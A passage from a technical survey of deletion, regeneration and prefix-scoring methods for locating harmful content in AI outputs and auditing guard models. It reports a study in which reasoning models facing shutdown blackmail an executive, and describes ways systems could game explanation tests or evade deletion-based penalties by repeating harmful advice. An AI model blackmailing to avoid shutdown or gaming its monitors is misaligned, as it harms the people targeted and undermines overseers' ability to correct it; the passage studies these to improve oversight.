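One possible cause of the poor labels is the instructions given to GPT-4o-mini. It was told to make as few deletions as possible, but the worked example also deleted words from harmless sentences, cutting "request" from a polite refusal and "regardless of" from a sentence about treating people with respect. A model that followed the example would label harmless words as harmful.

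A more basic problem with the method is that a deletion can show that a word is necessary for the harm without showing that the harm is in that word. For example, deleting "stop" from "You can stop your blood thinner today" makes the instruction meaningless, so the shortest edit marks only that ordinary word. People would probably mark the whole instruction.

Here GPT-4o-mini chose the words and no scorer measured the effect of each deletion, so this was not a deletion test in the usual sense. Its failure is a reason for caution about asking a model to mark harm by editing, but only weak evidence against ranking segments by their measured effects.

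### When the scorer relies on a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a feature that tends to occur with harmful or harmless text in the training data but doesn't make a text harmful or harmless. When a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful deletion test identifies the shortcut rather than the harm, as with the guard that flagged "coke" when the word meant a drink.

*Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a chatbot that explains how to reach the dark web and then adds a warning. A classifier that has learned to associate "I must remind you that" with harmless responses labels the whole response non-toxic. Apologies had a similar effect on most of the judging models that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested.

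Suppose that a reply tells a user to stop a blood thinner and then says, "I must remind you that everyone is different." With invented scores, the deletion test might give:

| Text that the scorer receives | Harm score | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 0.35 | |
| Without the dangerous advice | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Without the reminder | 0.90 | −0.55 |

The reminder has the largest effect, although it does not make the advice safer. The negative sign is useful here because it shows which text hides the danger from the filter. But with a threshold of 0.5, the filter would not flag this reply, so a reviewer who tested only flagged outputs would never see the result.

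A deletion test can also single out a harmless sentence because it contains an alarming word. Suppose a reply to a person with type 1 diabetes says, "This killer workout burns fat fast. Skip your insulin that day." A crude scorer might give the reply a harm score of 0.80 because of the word "killer". Deleting the first sentence could lower the score to 0.15, while deleting the second might leave it at 0.78. The test correctly identifies what moved the scorer, but anyone who removed only the first sentence would leave the dangerous advice in place.

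The SurfaceRisk results suggest that alarming words did not drive most of the verdicts in Subramanian and colleagues' tests. Deleting the words SurfaceRisk ranked highest changed only 7.2% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts and 7.0% of ShieldGemma's, fewer than random deletion did. Even when every word on the list of alarming words was kept, deleting other words changed 46.2% of the verdicts from MTAG-Probe's classifier, almost as many as without that restriction.

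However, users who lead a chatbot step by step into an unsafe reply have good reason to avoid alarming words. In the MTAG-Bench test set, the list flagged 59.3% of unsafe conversations at its lowest threshold, but also 50.0% of harmless ones. These results do not rule out a strong reaction to alarming words in ordinary chatbot answers.

A tester can look for a shortcut by changing the suspicious wording while keeping the meaning. If changing "This killer workout burns fat fast" to "This effective workout burns fat fast" lowers the score almost as much as deleting the sentence, the scorer was reacting to "killer". Human markings also help if the reviewer makes them before seeing the deletion effects. An unmarked sentence with a large effect may be a shortcut or harm that the reviewer overlooked, so it is worth rereading.

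## Truncating or regenerating the output instead of deleting from it

Deleting the remark about bruising cannot show whether it led the chatbot to write the dangerous sentence, because the chatbot had the remark in its context when it wrote that sentence, and the deletion leaves the sentence unchanged. A regeneration test instead has the same model write the rest of the text again. The replay test on MTAG-Bench did this after changing the user's words. Other researchers have done it with sentences the model itself wrote, mostly in its written reasoning.

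### Regenerating from a chosen sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affected its final answer. For sentence i, the steps are:

1. Keep everything before sentence i and have the model write the rest 100 times. Each continuation begins with some replacement for sentence i.
2. Keep sentence i as well, and have the model write the rest another 100 times.
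3. Discard the continuations from step 1 whose replacement means nearly the same as the original sentence. An embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, measures the similarity. The cutoff is the median similarity in the data, about 0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

The third step matters because a model often writes much the same sentence again, and those continuations show nothing about what happens without it. The importance of the sentence is

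importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)],

where Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is its replacement, and ≉ means that the two differ in meaning. A is the final answer when the model continues from Sᵢ, and A′ is the final answer when it continues from the replacement. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)).

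The sum runs over the possible answers a, and the result is zero if the two distributions are identical.

For a test of harm, the outcome can be whether the finished output is unsafe. Suppose 60% of the chatbot's continuations tell the user to stop the medicine when the remark about bruising stays in place, and 20% do when a different sentence replaces it. The importance of the remark is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.33. Its deletion effect was only 0.02, but both numbers can be right because importance measures the remark's effect on what the chatbot writes next, not on the scorer's rating.

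The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made harm more or less likely. The tester should report the two percentages as well. Bogdan and colleagues also define a signed measure of one sentence's influence on a later one. It is the probability that the later sentence, or something close to it, appears when the earlier sentence is kept, minus the probability that it appears when the earlier sentence is replaced with a different one. In the example, the remark's influence on the dangerous sentence would be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The signed measure comes closest to showing what led the model to write the harmful part.

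Both measures depend on the embedding model. It might rate "You can stop your blood thinner today" and "Do not stop your blood thinner today" as near-copies because they share most of their words, so a tester should read a sample of the matches.

### Why an early answer can mislead

Truncation takes less compute when the model is interrupted after each sentence and made to answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues compared this with full regeneration on ten hard mathematics problems, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning for each problem. Calculations seemed to matter most when the model was forced to answer, but with regeneration the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

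One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led it to the right answer of 19. Regeneration showed a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13, but forced answers did not, because the model had made its plan but not yet done the calculation.

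The same could happen with harmful reasoning. A sentence that commits the model to a harmful plan may come long before any harmful detail. If the tester cuts the reasoning off after that sentence and forces an answer, the answer could still be harmless. The later details may then look important only because the tester stopped the model before it could produce them.

### When the model writes the idea again

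Regeneration has its own version of the problem with repeated content. If the tester replaces a sentence, the model may express the same idea three sentences later, and the outcome will hardly change. *Thought Anchors* leaves this problem open. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address it by measuring a sentence's *resilience*:

1. Regenerate the text from the sentence onward.
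2. Search the new text for the closest match to the original sentence.
3. If the match is close enough, add one to the count and regenerate from the matching sentence.
4. Stop when no close match appears, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

The count shows how many interventions the idea survived. Macar and colleagues then define a stricter importance measure, which uses only the continuations where the idea never returns:

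importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

The earlier formula requires only the first replacement sentence to differ from the original. This one requires every later sentence to differ too.

The stricter measure requires extra computing, and it may also be biased. The tester selects the continuations where the idea happened not to return, rather than preventing it from returning. These continuations may differ from the rest in other ways that also affect the outcome.

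### The blackmail study

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario from earlier research at Anthropic. In the scenario, an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. It also learns that the only person who can stop this, an executive named Kyle, is having an affair. Macar and colleagues gave the scenario to four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

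A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or stating a wish to survive.

By the basic measure, all types of sentence were about equally important. By the stricter measure, self-preservation sentences had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, while planning sentences had more. Self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

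If there were only two outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a change from 50% to about 54%. With 100 continuations, chance alone typically moves a 50% rate by five points, so an effect this small would be undetectable for any single sentence.

Sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no measurable influence on whether the models resorted to blackmail. Yet a reviewer would mark such a sentence, and deleting it might greatly change a guard model's score for the reasoning.

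The models may still have had a drive towards self-preservation. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and note that their method can't show what happens inside the models. The prompt also contains all the emails about the shutdown and an instruction to consider what the assistant's situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Replacing a sentence in the reasoning leaves these in place, so the sentence may add nothing to a motive that the prompt already supplies. A tester who wanted to study the motive would have to change the prompt.

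The method itself also partly produces the result for planning. A continuation with no sentence resembling a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end with a threat to him. Selecting such continuations would therefore make planning sentences look important even if each one only recorded a decision the model had already made.

### Handwritten edits and the model's own alternatives

A tester could save effort by writing the replacement sentence by hand. Macar and colleagues tested whether this works by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or a different run of the same model. For comparison, they had the model continue from the insertion point many times and picked a sentence with the desired meaning from those continuations.

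The first three kinds of sentence had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, or whistleblowing in a second scenario. The model's own alternatives had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behavior completely. The researchers also checked the text just after each insertion. This table gives the share of insertions that the model ignored:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
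|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Same model, same point in the text | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two decision scenarios, the model ignored its own alternatives least often, probably partly because they fit the surrounding text. A handwritten sentence like "Actually, I'm not sure about this" may not refer to anything in particular, so the model can continue as before.

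In mathematics, the order was reversed and the model ignored handwritten sentences least. Macar and colleagues suggest this is because mathematical corrections depend less on context. So handwritten edits aren't always weaker, but a small effect from one is still poor evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of how natural a sentence is, because the model's own alternatives differed in wording and may have been more specific.

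### When no single sentence is responsible

Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they took a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt with no hint, then its first two, and so on, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from each point.

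The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint also seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint. A tester who replaced one sentence at a time might find only small effects and miss the sentences' combined influence.

Another of their experiments shows the opposite mistake, blaming a sentence only because it accompanies the outcome. A model judged whether to interview job applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but writing the sentence had almost no effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. Similarly, when a harmful sentence appears near the end of an output, the model may have been nearly certain to write it several sentences earlier.

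### What regeneration requires

The reasoning traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of that length would need about 14,400 continuations. If each one ended roughly where the original did, the model would have to generate about 30 million tokens. A five-sentence chatbot answer would need only about 500 short continuations, but a scorer would also have to judge each one. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

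For the job applications, they used a design that needed less computation, with 500 reasoning traces for each version of a résumé but only one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. This can show which kinds of sentence matter, but not whether a particular sentence mattered in a particular output.

The tester also needs access to the model that produced the output and a way to make it continue from a partial text with the original prompt and settings. Someone who has only a saved transcript can run a deletion test but not a regeneration test. If the developer has updated the model since, the result applies to the new version.

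Regeneration also works only if the outcome varies between continuations. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If a chatbot gives the dangerous advice in every continuation, no sentence will seem to matter, and the cause probably lies in the prompt or the model's training.

A tester with access to the model's internals can use a faster method. Bogdan and colleagues left the text unchanged but blocked the model's attention to one sentence, then measured how much its predictions for each later sentence changed. On average, the results correlated at only 0.20 with those from regeneration. The correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where indirect effects matter less. Blocking attention also gives the model an unnatural input, much as deletion gives one to a scorer.

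### Finding where an output becomes unsafe

*Prefix scoring* also truncates the output, but it doesn't need the model that wrote it. The tester scores the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and looks for the point where the score first crosses the threshold for "unsafe". Here are possible scores for the original blood-thinner answer:

| Text that the scorer receives | Harm score |
|---|---|
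| Sentence 1 | 0.05 |
| Sentences 1–2 | 0.08 |
| Sentences 1–3 | 0.95 |
| Sentences 1–4 | 0.96 |
| Full answer | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the onset is sentence 3. The test takes five scorings, one fewer than deleting single sentences does. Each shortened text is unfinished but has no gaps, so its sentences still follow each other normally.

Prefix scoring also handles repeated advice better than deletion does. If two sentences tell the user to stop the medicine, the score jumps at the first, even though deleting either one alone would barely change it. But the score is already high by the second sentence, so the test doesn't detect that one. The tester could cut the first sentence and score the prefixes again, but that adds a deletion test, with the usual risk from the gap it leaves in the text.

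For the two medicines that both contain paracetamol, the score would rise at whichever sentence came second. The onset marks where the combination became complete, so that sentence alone isn't to blame. The test can also flag bad advice before reaching the correction that follows. Lenin and colleagues built HaloGuard 2.0 so that once it flags a response, the verdict stays "unsafe" whatever comes next. That makes sense for a filter that has to stop a response before the user reads it, but an answer that quotes a myth and then refutes it could be flagged at the quotation.

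### How guard developers label the onset

Guards that check a response while the model is still writing it need training data that shows where harm begins. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a way to produce these labels automatically by combining prefixes with regeneration. For each token in an unsafe response:

1. Several language models continue the text from that token.
2. A guard model judges each completed response. The token passes this step if at least 85% of the responses are unsafe or controversial.
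3. A large language model then judges the text up to that token, without guessing what might follow.

The onset is the first token that passes both checks. The continuations show whether harm is likely to follow, but a language model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, so in the last step the judge checks whether the text so far is already harmful.

Every token after the onset then gets the same label as the whole response. In the blood-thinner answer, this would label the advice to drink water and the warning to call an ambulance as unsafe. The labels are useful for deciding when to stop a response, but they can't show which later sentences are harmful.

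To test the guard trained on these labels, the Qwen Team had annotators mark the first unsafe sentence in each response, because they agreed too little about individual tokens. The first token the guard flagged was in the marked sentence in almost 86% of 813 responses. On 569 outputs that included written reasoning, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. These figures may be somewhat high, because the team removed examples on which the annotators disagreed.

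Lenin and colleagues got their onset labels in two ways. For their first training set, a judging model quoted the earliest harmful span, and a program found the quotation in the response. If two judges disagreed, the response didn't count in training. For the set that corrected the guard's errors, they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful part began.

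In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) score whole sentences instead of tokens because a partial sentence can be hard to judge. For example, "You can stop your blood thinner" might continue with "only if your doctor agrees". They trained their guard on about 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the first unsafe sentence. Across five test sets, the guard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

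Those figures measure how soon the guard flags a response after it begins, not how close the flag is to the start of the harm. On WildGuardTest, the guard flagged 83% of unsafe responses at the first sentence. It flagged only 4.5% of the safe responses in that set, many of which answer harmful-sounding prompts, so it can't have been judging the prompt alone. But when the first sentence agrees to a dangerous request, the guard may correctly flag the response before any dangerous detail appears, so an early flag doesn't necessarily locate the harmful content.

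Running such guards takes little time compared with regeneration. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check, and the checks can run while the model writes the next sentence. HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when it monitors 64 responses at once.

### Guards that react too early

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, chose 300 responses with easily located unsafe passages, had people mark the tokens that contained explicit risk, and compared those marks with when several guards reacted. Two guards trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the 7-billion-parameter detector from *From Judgment to Interference*, tended to react before the first marked token. Fang and colleagues think these guards respond to alarming keywords instead of the meaning of the text.

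This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 86% that the Qwen Team reported, because the two tests measured different things and used different responses. A guard can react in the right sentence and still be early if the explicit detail comes at the end of that sentence. Fang and colleagues compared the overall distribution of reaction points with the distribution of marked onsets, so their result doesn't show how early a guard was on any particular response.

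The evidence for their own guard, NExT-Guard, has the same limitation. NExT-Guard monitors features inside an existing guard model and needs no token labels. Its reaction points had nearly the same distribution as the human markings, but it could have reacted early on some responses and late on others. They also tested it mainly with Qwen models.

Lenin and colleagues found a more extreme case in their own guard. Before they corrected it, when it flagged an unsafe response that turned harmful partway through, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began. On the matched pairs that showed it relied on the prompt, it flagged both replies in 45.8% of cases and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, a mistake that a guard that judged the replies would sometimes make.

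Correcting the problem involved a trade-off between overall verdicts and finding where harm begins. In an earlier round of training, a guard trained further on the corrective data scored 72.6% on detecting the onset of harm, but its average F1 on standard tests was 76.3. Averaging its weights with those of the original guard raised the F1 to 81.0 and lowered the onset score to 47.6%. Lenin and colleagues released an averaged model, so the released version is not the best one for locating the onset.

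To check whether the guard flagged an output before any harmful content appeared, a tester can cut the output at the first flag and have someone read only the text up to that point. If that text is harmless, the guard flagged it because of the prompt, an alarming word or a prediction of what would come next, and the tester still has to find the harmful passage.

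## Using deletion tests in oversight

People who oversee AI models can use deletion results to highlight passages for a reviewer, check the reasons a guard model gives, redact an output, label training data or find faults in a scorer. A result that helps with one of these tasks can mislead in another. For example, if deleting a harmless word changes the score, that can help find a fault in the scorer but could mislead a reviewer looking for harmful content.

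### Highlighting passages for a reviewer

Highlights might make reviewers faster or more accurate. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested both speed and accuracy with 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no help, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted and tagged by role, such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison".

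The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Tagged highlights saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the policy rule made no measurable difference. With the highlights, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster, 52% didn't change and 12% became slower. The slower ones had all started with the highlighted posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material.

The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts with deliberately wrong highlights. Calabrese and colleagues had not expected it to improve, because professional moderators are already accurate. The researchers also measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, which may be less reliable than the moderators' own judgments.

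A deletion test would probably supply worse highlights than those used in the study. About 80% of the posts had correct highlights taken from an annotated dataset. Calabrese and colleagues did not use a model's highlights because the best available model had an F1 of only 53%. Deletion also produces no tags, and the study did not test highlights without them, so the 7.4% time saving may not apply to highlighting alone. However, reviewers might save more time on a 40-sentence output than on a short post, because they have more text to search.

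The main risk is that reviewers trust the highlights too much. *HoT* (2025) studied answers with the supporting facts highlighted and found that highlighting can increase people's confidence in an answer even when it is wrong. Calabrese and colleagues also cite an experiment in which wrong explanations seemed to change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hate speech.

The worst mistake a reviewer could make with a long output would be to read only the highlighted sentence and miss harm elsewhere. Highlights therefore need high recall, even if they include some harmless text. An organization could measure the risk by hiding the highlights on a random sample of outputs and comparing how much harm reviewers find with and without them.

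Showing reviewers where the evidence conflicts might also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. For deletion tests, this would be a note that deleting a sentence lowered the score but replacing it did not.

### Checking a guard's stated reasons

Some guard models list the words behind each verdict. If deleting those words barely changes the score, the verdict may not have depended on them, but the score can also stay the same because similar content appears elsewhere in the text. A convincing check therefore needs to compare the result with that of deleting random words, and to account for repetition.

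ARBITER, the guard that Islam and colleagues built, writes an argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then weighs the two and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists exact phrases from the prompt. To test these phrases, the researchers took prompts that ARBITER had correctly classified as unsafe, deleted the first one, two, three or all of the listed phrases, and ran the guard again. They did this for each of three versions of ARBITER on each of three datasets.

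The unsafe probability averaged 0.99 before deletion. Averaged over the four amounts of deletion, it fell by between 0.296 and 0.699, with a mean of 0.531 across the nine combinations. Deleting all the listed phrases lowered it by between 0.439 and 0.808. In the weakest case, the average probability was still 0.561 after this full deletion, so many of those verdicts probably stayed "unsafe".

The test had no control in which random phrases were deleted, so it does not show that the listed phrases mattered more than other words. A score of 0.99 has almost no room to rise, so damage to the text could show up only as a fall. If deleting random phrases of the same length lowered the probability by 0.40, the choice of phrases would explain only about 0.13 of the average fall. If random deletions lowered it by 0.05, the same average would be strong evidence that the listed phrases mattered more.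 ARBITER also writes new arguments each time it runs, so the fall includes the effect of those changes.

The version of ARBITER trained and tested on the WildGuardMix dataset chose the phrases that best matched the reference labels, with an F1 of 78.1%, but deleting them produced the smallest average fall. The largest fall came from a version with an F1 of 65.0%. The datasets may explain part of this mismatch, since all three versions had their smallest falls on WildGuardMix.

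LEG, the guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, is a smaller network that classifies the prompt and labels each word. Masking the word it rated most unsafe lowered one version's F1 for prompt verdicts from 86.5% to 66.7% on the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, and masking three words lowered it to 40.4%. On WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered a similar version's F1 only from 87.1% to 77.0%. This test didn't include masking random words as a control either.

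A newer guard, LR-Guard, replaces ARBITER's written arguments with 32 extra tokens that the network processes internally. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* that LR-Guard takes 61 milliseconds per prompt in batches of 50, compared with 664 for ARBITER. They compared the phrases LR-Guard lists with the same kind of reference labels, but did not test the effect of deleting those phrases.

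Replacing the internal tokens' values with values from another prompt with the same correct label raised LR-Guard's confidence in the right verdict on average, while using values from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. This shows that the internal tokens affect the verdict, but not that the listed phrases do.

| Guard | Compared with reference labels | Deletion test | Random control |
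|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | Yes | Masked the top one, two or three words | No |
| ARBITER | Yes | Deleted one, two, three or all listed phrases | No |
| LR-Guard | Yes | No | No |

LR-Guard can also convert its internal values back into written arguments, but it does so after reaching its verdict, and the text does not affect that verdict. One annotator compared 100 of these reconstructions with ARBITER's reasoning. All three parts kept the original meaning in 72% of cases. In 15% of cases, the reconstructed conclusion did not match LR-Guard's verdict.

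Guards that write their reasons before the verdict can give a verdict that contradicts those reasons. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that identify a harmful intent and then answer "safe", and others that answer "unsafe" after giving reasons that don't justify it. Deletion is a poor test of a guard that answers "safe", because its harm score is already low. Testers should therefore check that the reasons and the verdict agree before deleting anything.

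### Redacting an output and scoring it again

If deleting a sentence brings an output's rating below the threshold, the low rating isn't independent evidence that the remaining text is safe. The tester chose that deletion because it lowered the same scorer's rating.

Trying more redactions makes this worse. Suppose an output stays harmful whichever of its 40 sentences the tester removes, and the scorer has a 2% chance of wrongly clearing each shortened version. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong clearance would be

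1 − 0.98^40 = 0.55.

Errors on such similar texts are probably not independent, so the true figure would differ, but every extra attempt is another chance for a mistake. Searching for the shortest redaction also favors deleting only what triggered the scorer, even if that leaves the dangerous advice in place.

A second scorer gives better evidence if the tester did not use it to choose the redaction and it is unlikely to make the same errors as the first. LR-Guard would be a poor check on ARBITER, for example, because its developers trained it partly to reproduce ARBITER's probabilities.

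A second scorer can also flag too much. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a judging model with human raters on 120 clinical items. The judge rated 44% of the items unsafe, while the human majority rated 6.7% unsafe. The judge caught every item that the human majority considered unsafe, but there were only about eight of these, and about 45 of the roughly 53 items it flagged were false alarms. Redacting every flagged item would have removed text from many that needed no change.

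On a separate set of responses, two clinicians reviewed cases that the first judge had rated unsafe and a second judge, Sonnet, had rated safe. They agreed with Sonnet in all 46 cases they could assess. But the researchers had dropped 23% of the responses in that set as truncated or impossible to judge, and a disproportionate share of these were responses that both judges had rated unsafe.

A person should therefore confirm that the original output is harmful before anyone redacts it, and should then read the redacted version, because the redaction may have removed a necessary warning or left harmful advice that both scorers missed. Redaction also doesn't change the model, which could write the same advice again.

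### Producing training labels

Developers who want a guard to identify harmful words need many labeled examples, and deletion tests could produce them with little effort. But the labels need to mark harmful words, and deletion tests find the words that affect an existing scorer's output, which may be harmless. A new guard trained on one scorer's deletion effects could learn that "killer workout" is harmful and that "Skip your insulin" is not. If a text repeats harmful advice, deleting one copy has only a small effect on the score, so each copy would be wrongly labeled "harmless".

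The LEG researchers' comparisons suggest that methods based on masking can produce poor labels. They applied LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking tokens, to guards without built-in explanations. These are the F1 scores for unsafe words when training and testing used the same dataset:

| Method | AEGIS 2.0 | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7% | 17.7% |
| SHAP | 45.9% | 21.5% |
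| LEG | 79.6% | 66.0% |

The comparison favors LEG because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels. LIME and SHAP may also have correctly identified the words that affected the guard's output.

The reference labels are imperfect too. The researchers got them by asking GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was considered safe and, in a separate request, why it was considered unsafe. They used its word labels only if it gave the correct verdict both times despite the leading questions, and kept only the words that appeared in both answers. This produced labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

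One human expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The expert's marks agreed moderately with the reference labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about where a phrase began and ended. For example, the model might mark "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone".

Developers could filter deletion labels in a similar way, keeping a label only when two removal operations and a keep-only test agree. This would discard many examples, but may not hurt performance much. The medium-sized version of LEG reached an F1 of 73.9% for unsafe words with word labels for only 20% of the AEGIS 2.0 prompts, compared with 76.6% with all the available labels. On ToxicChat, the figures were 54.4% and 59.9%. If this also holds for AI outputs, a small set of labels that people have checked would be more useful than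 a large set of unchecked ones.

### Finding a scorer's faults

Deletion tests are best suited to finding a scorer's faults, because the developer wants to know what affected the score, which is what these tests measure. The test needs outputs whose correct verdict people have already decided. Large positive effects then help explain false alarms, and large negative effects help explain missed harm.

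One example could be a coincidence, so developers should look for patterns. Suppose a developer tests 200 false alarms and finds that 30 depend on the word "kill" in phrases like "kill the lights". If rewording those phrases lowers the scores, the developer can add examples with both wordings to the next round of training.

XSTest is a good place to start. This collection of prompts includes harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts and LR-Guard flagged 4.0%. Deletion tests on those prompts could show whether a few words account for most of the errors.

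A scorer's reaction to the gap left by a deletion can also be a fault, depending on how the scorer is used. A scorer that rates fragments as unsafe is a problem for a company that uses it to check responses as they are being generated. This matters less if the scorer only receives complete answers.

Some monitoring systems have several parts that could be tested this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response. A deletion test could help explain the model-based reviewer's false alarms. It would be harder to use on activation probes, which read the monitored model's internal values, because the tester would have to rerun that model on each shortened text and the deletion would change its internal values for everything that follows.

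### When developers optimize for the test

Deletion scores become less informative if developers train systems to improve them. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can go. They left a text classifier and its explanations unchanged but added a second network that recognizes three kinds of input:

- For a complete text, the system returns the classifier's usual answer.
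- For a text without the words in the explanation, it sets the probability of the original label to 0.
- For the explanation's words alone, it sets that probability to 1.

The system therefore behaves normally until someone tests it. On film reviews, its comprehensiveness scores rose sharply:

| How the explanation's words were chosen | Original classifier | With the second network |
|---|---|---|
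| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4% throughout. Even random words scored higher with the second network in place than LIME's choices had with the original classifier.

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of the sufficiency measure so that higher is better. If the classifier gives the full text a probability of c, comprehensiveness can be at most c and sufficiency at most 1 − c, so their sum can't exceed 1. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second network raised the sum for LIME from 0.16 to 1.00.

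Random controls might not expose this trick. If the second network reacts only when the explanation's own words are missing, random deletions will get normal scores, making the explanation look even better by comparison. The controls would help only if they also triggered the same reaction.

A separately trained evaluator does not fully solve the problem either. Hsia and colleagues also obtained the best possible EVAL-X scores with selections that merely encode the predicted label. For example, an explanation method could select a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

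Ordinary training could have a similar effect even if no developer builds such a system deliberately. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a valid score can stop being valid as more developers build systems mainly to raise it. If a company chose guards by their average deletion effect, it might end up with guards that rate any text with a gap as safe.

The model that writes the outputs could adapt too. If developers penalized it for sentences with large deletion effects, it could avoid the penalty by repeating its harmful advice, because deleting any one copy would then have little effect. It is safer to keep deletion scores out of training and to test the finished system with scorers and removal operations that were not used to train it.

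### A worked protocol for one flagged output

Suppose that a chatbot writes a 40-sentence reply to someone who takes a blood thinner and is about to have a tooth removed. A guard gives it a harm score of 0.93, and the threshold is 0.5. The tester could proceed as follows:

1. Save the prompt, the reply, the guard's version and its settings. If the guard's scores vary between runs, measure the variation first.
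2. Have a reviewer read the reply and mark any harmful sentences before seeing the deletion results. Here the reviewer marks sentences 12 and 31, which both tell the patient to stop the medicine without asking a doctor.
3. Remove each sentence in turn, first by cutting it and then by replacing it with a neutral sentence.
4. Run a keep-only test on each sentence, with the user's prompt still in place.
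5. Remove the marked sentences together, using both operations. If steps 3 and 4 point to other sentences, test those as well.
6. Remove 99 other pairs of sentences, chosen at random from pairs of similar length, using both operations.
7. Give the full and redacted replies to a second scorer with different training.
8. Have someone read the redacted reply.

Steps 3 to 6 take 321 scorings, including one of the full reply. At the speeds of the models Delaunay tested, that would take between 7 seconds and 4.5 minutes. The results might be:

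| Text that the scorer receives | Score after cutting | Score after neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reply without sentence 12 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Reply without sentence 31 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reply without any other single sentence | 0.89 or higher | 0.90 or higher |
| Reply without sentences 12 and 31 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Reply without a random pair | 0.86 or higher | 0.87 or higher |
| Second scorer, reply without sentences 12 and 31 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

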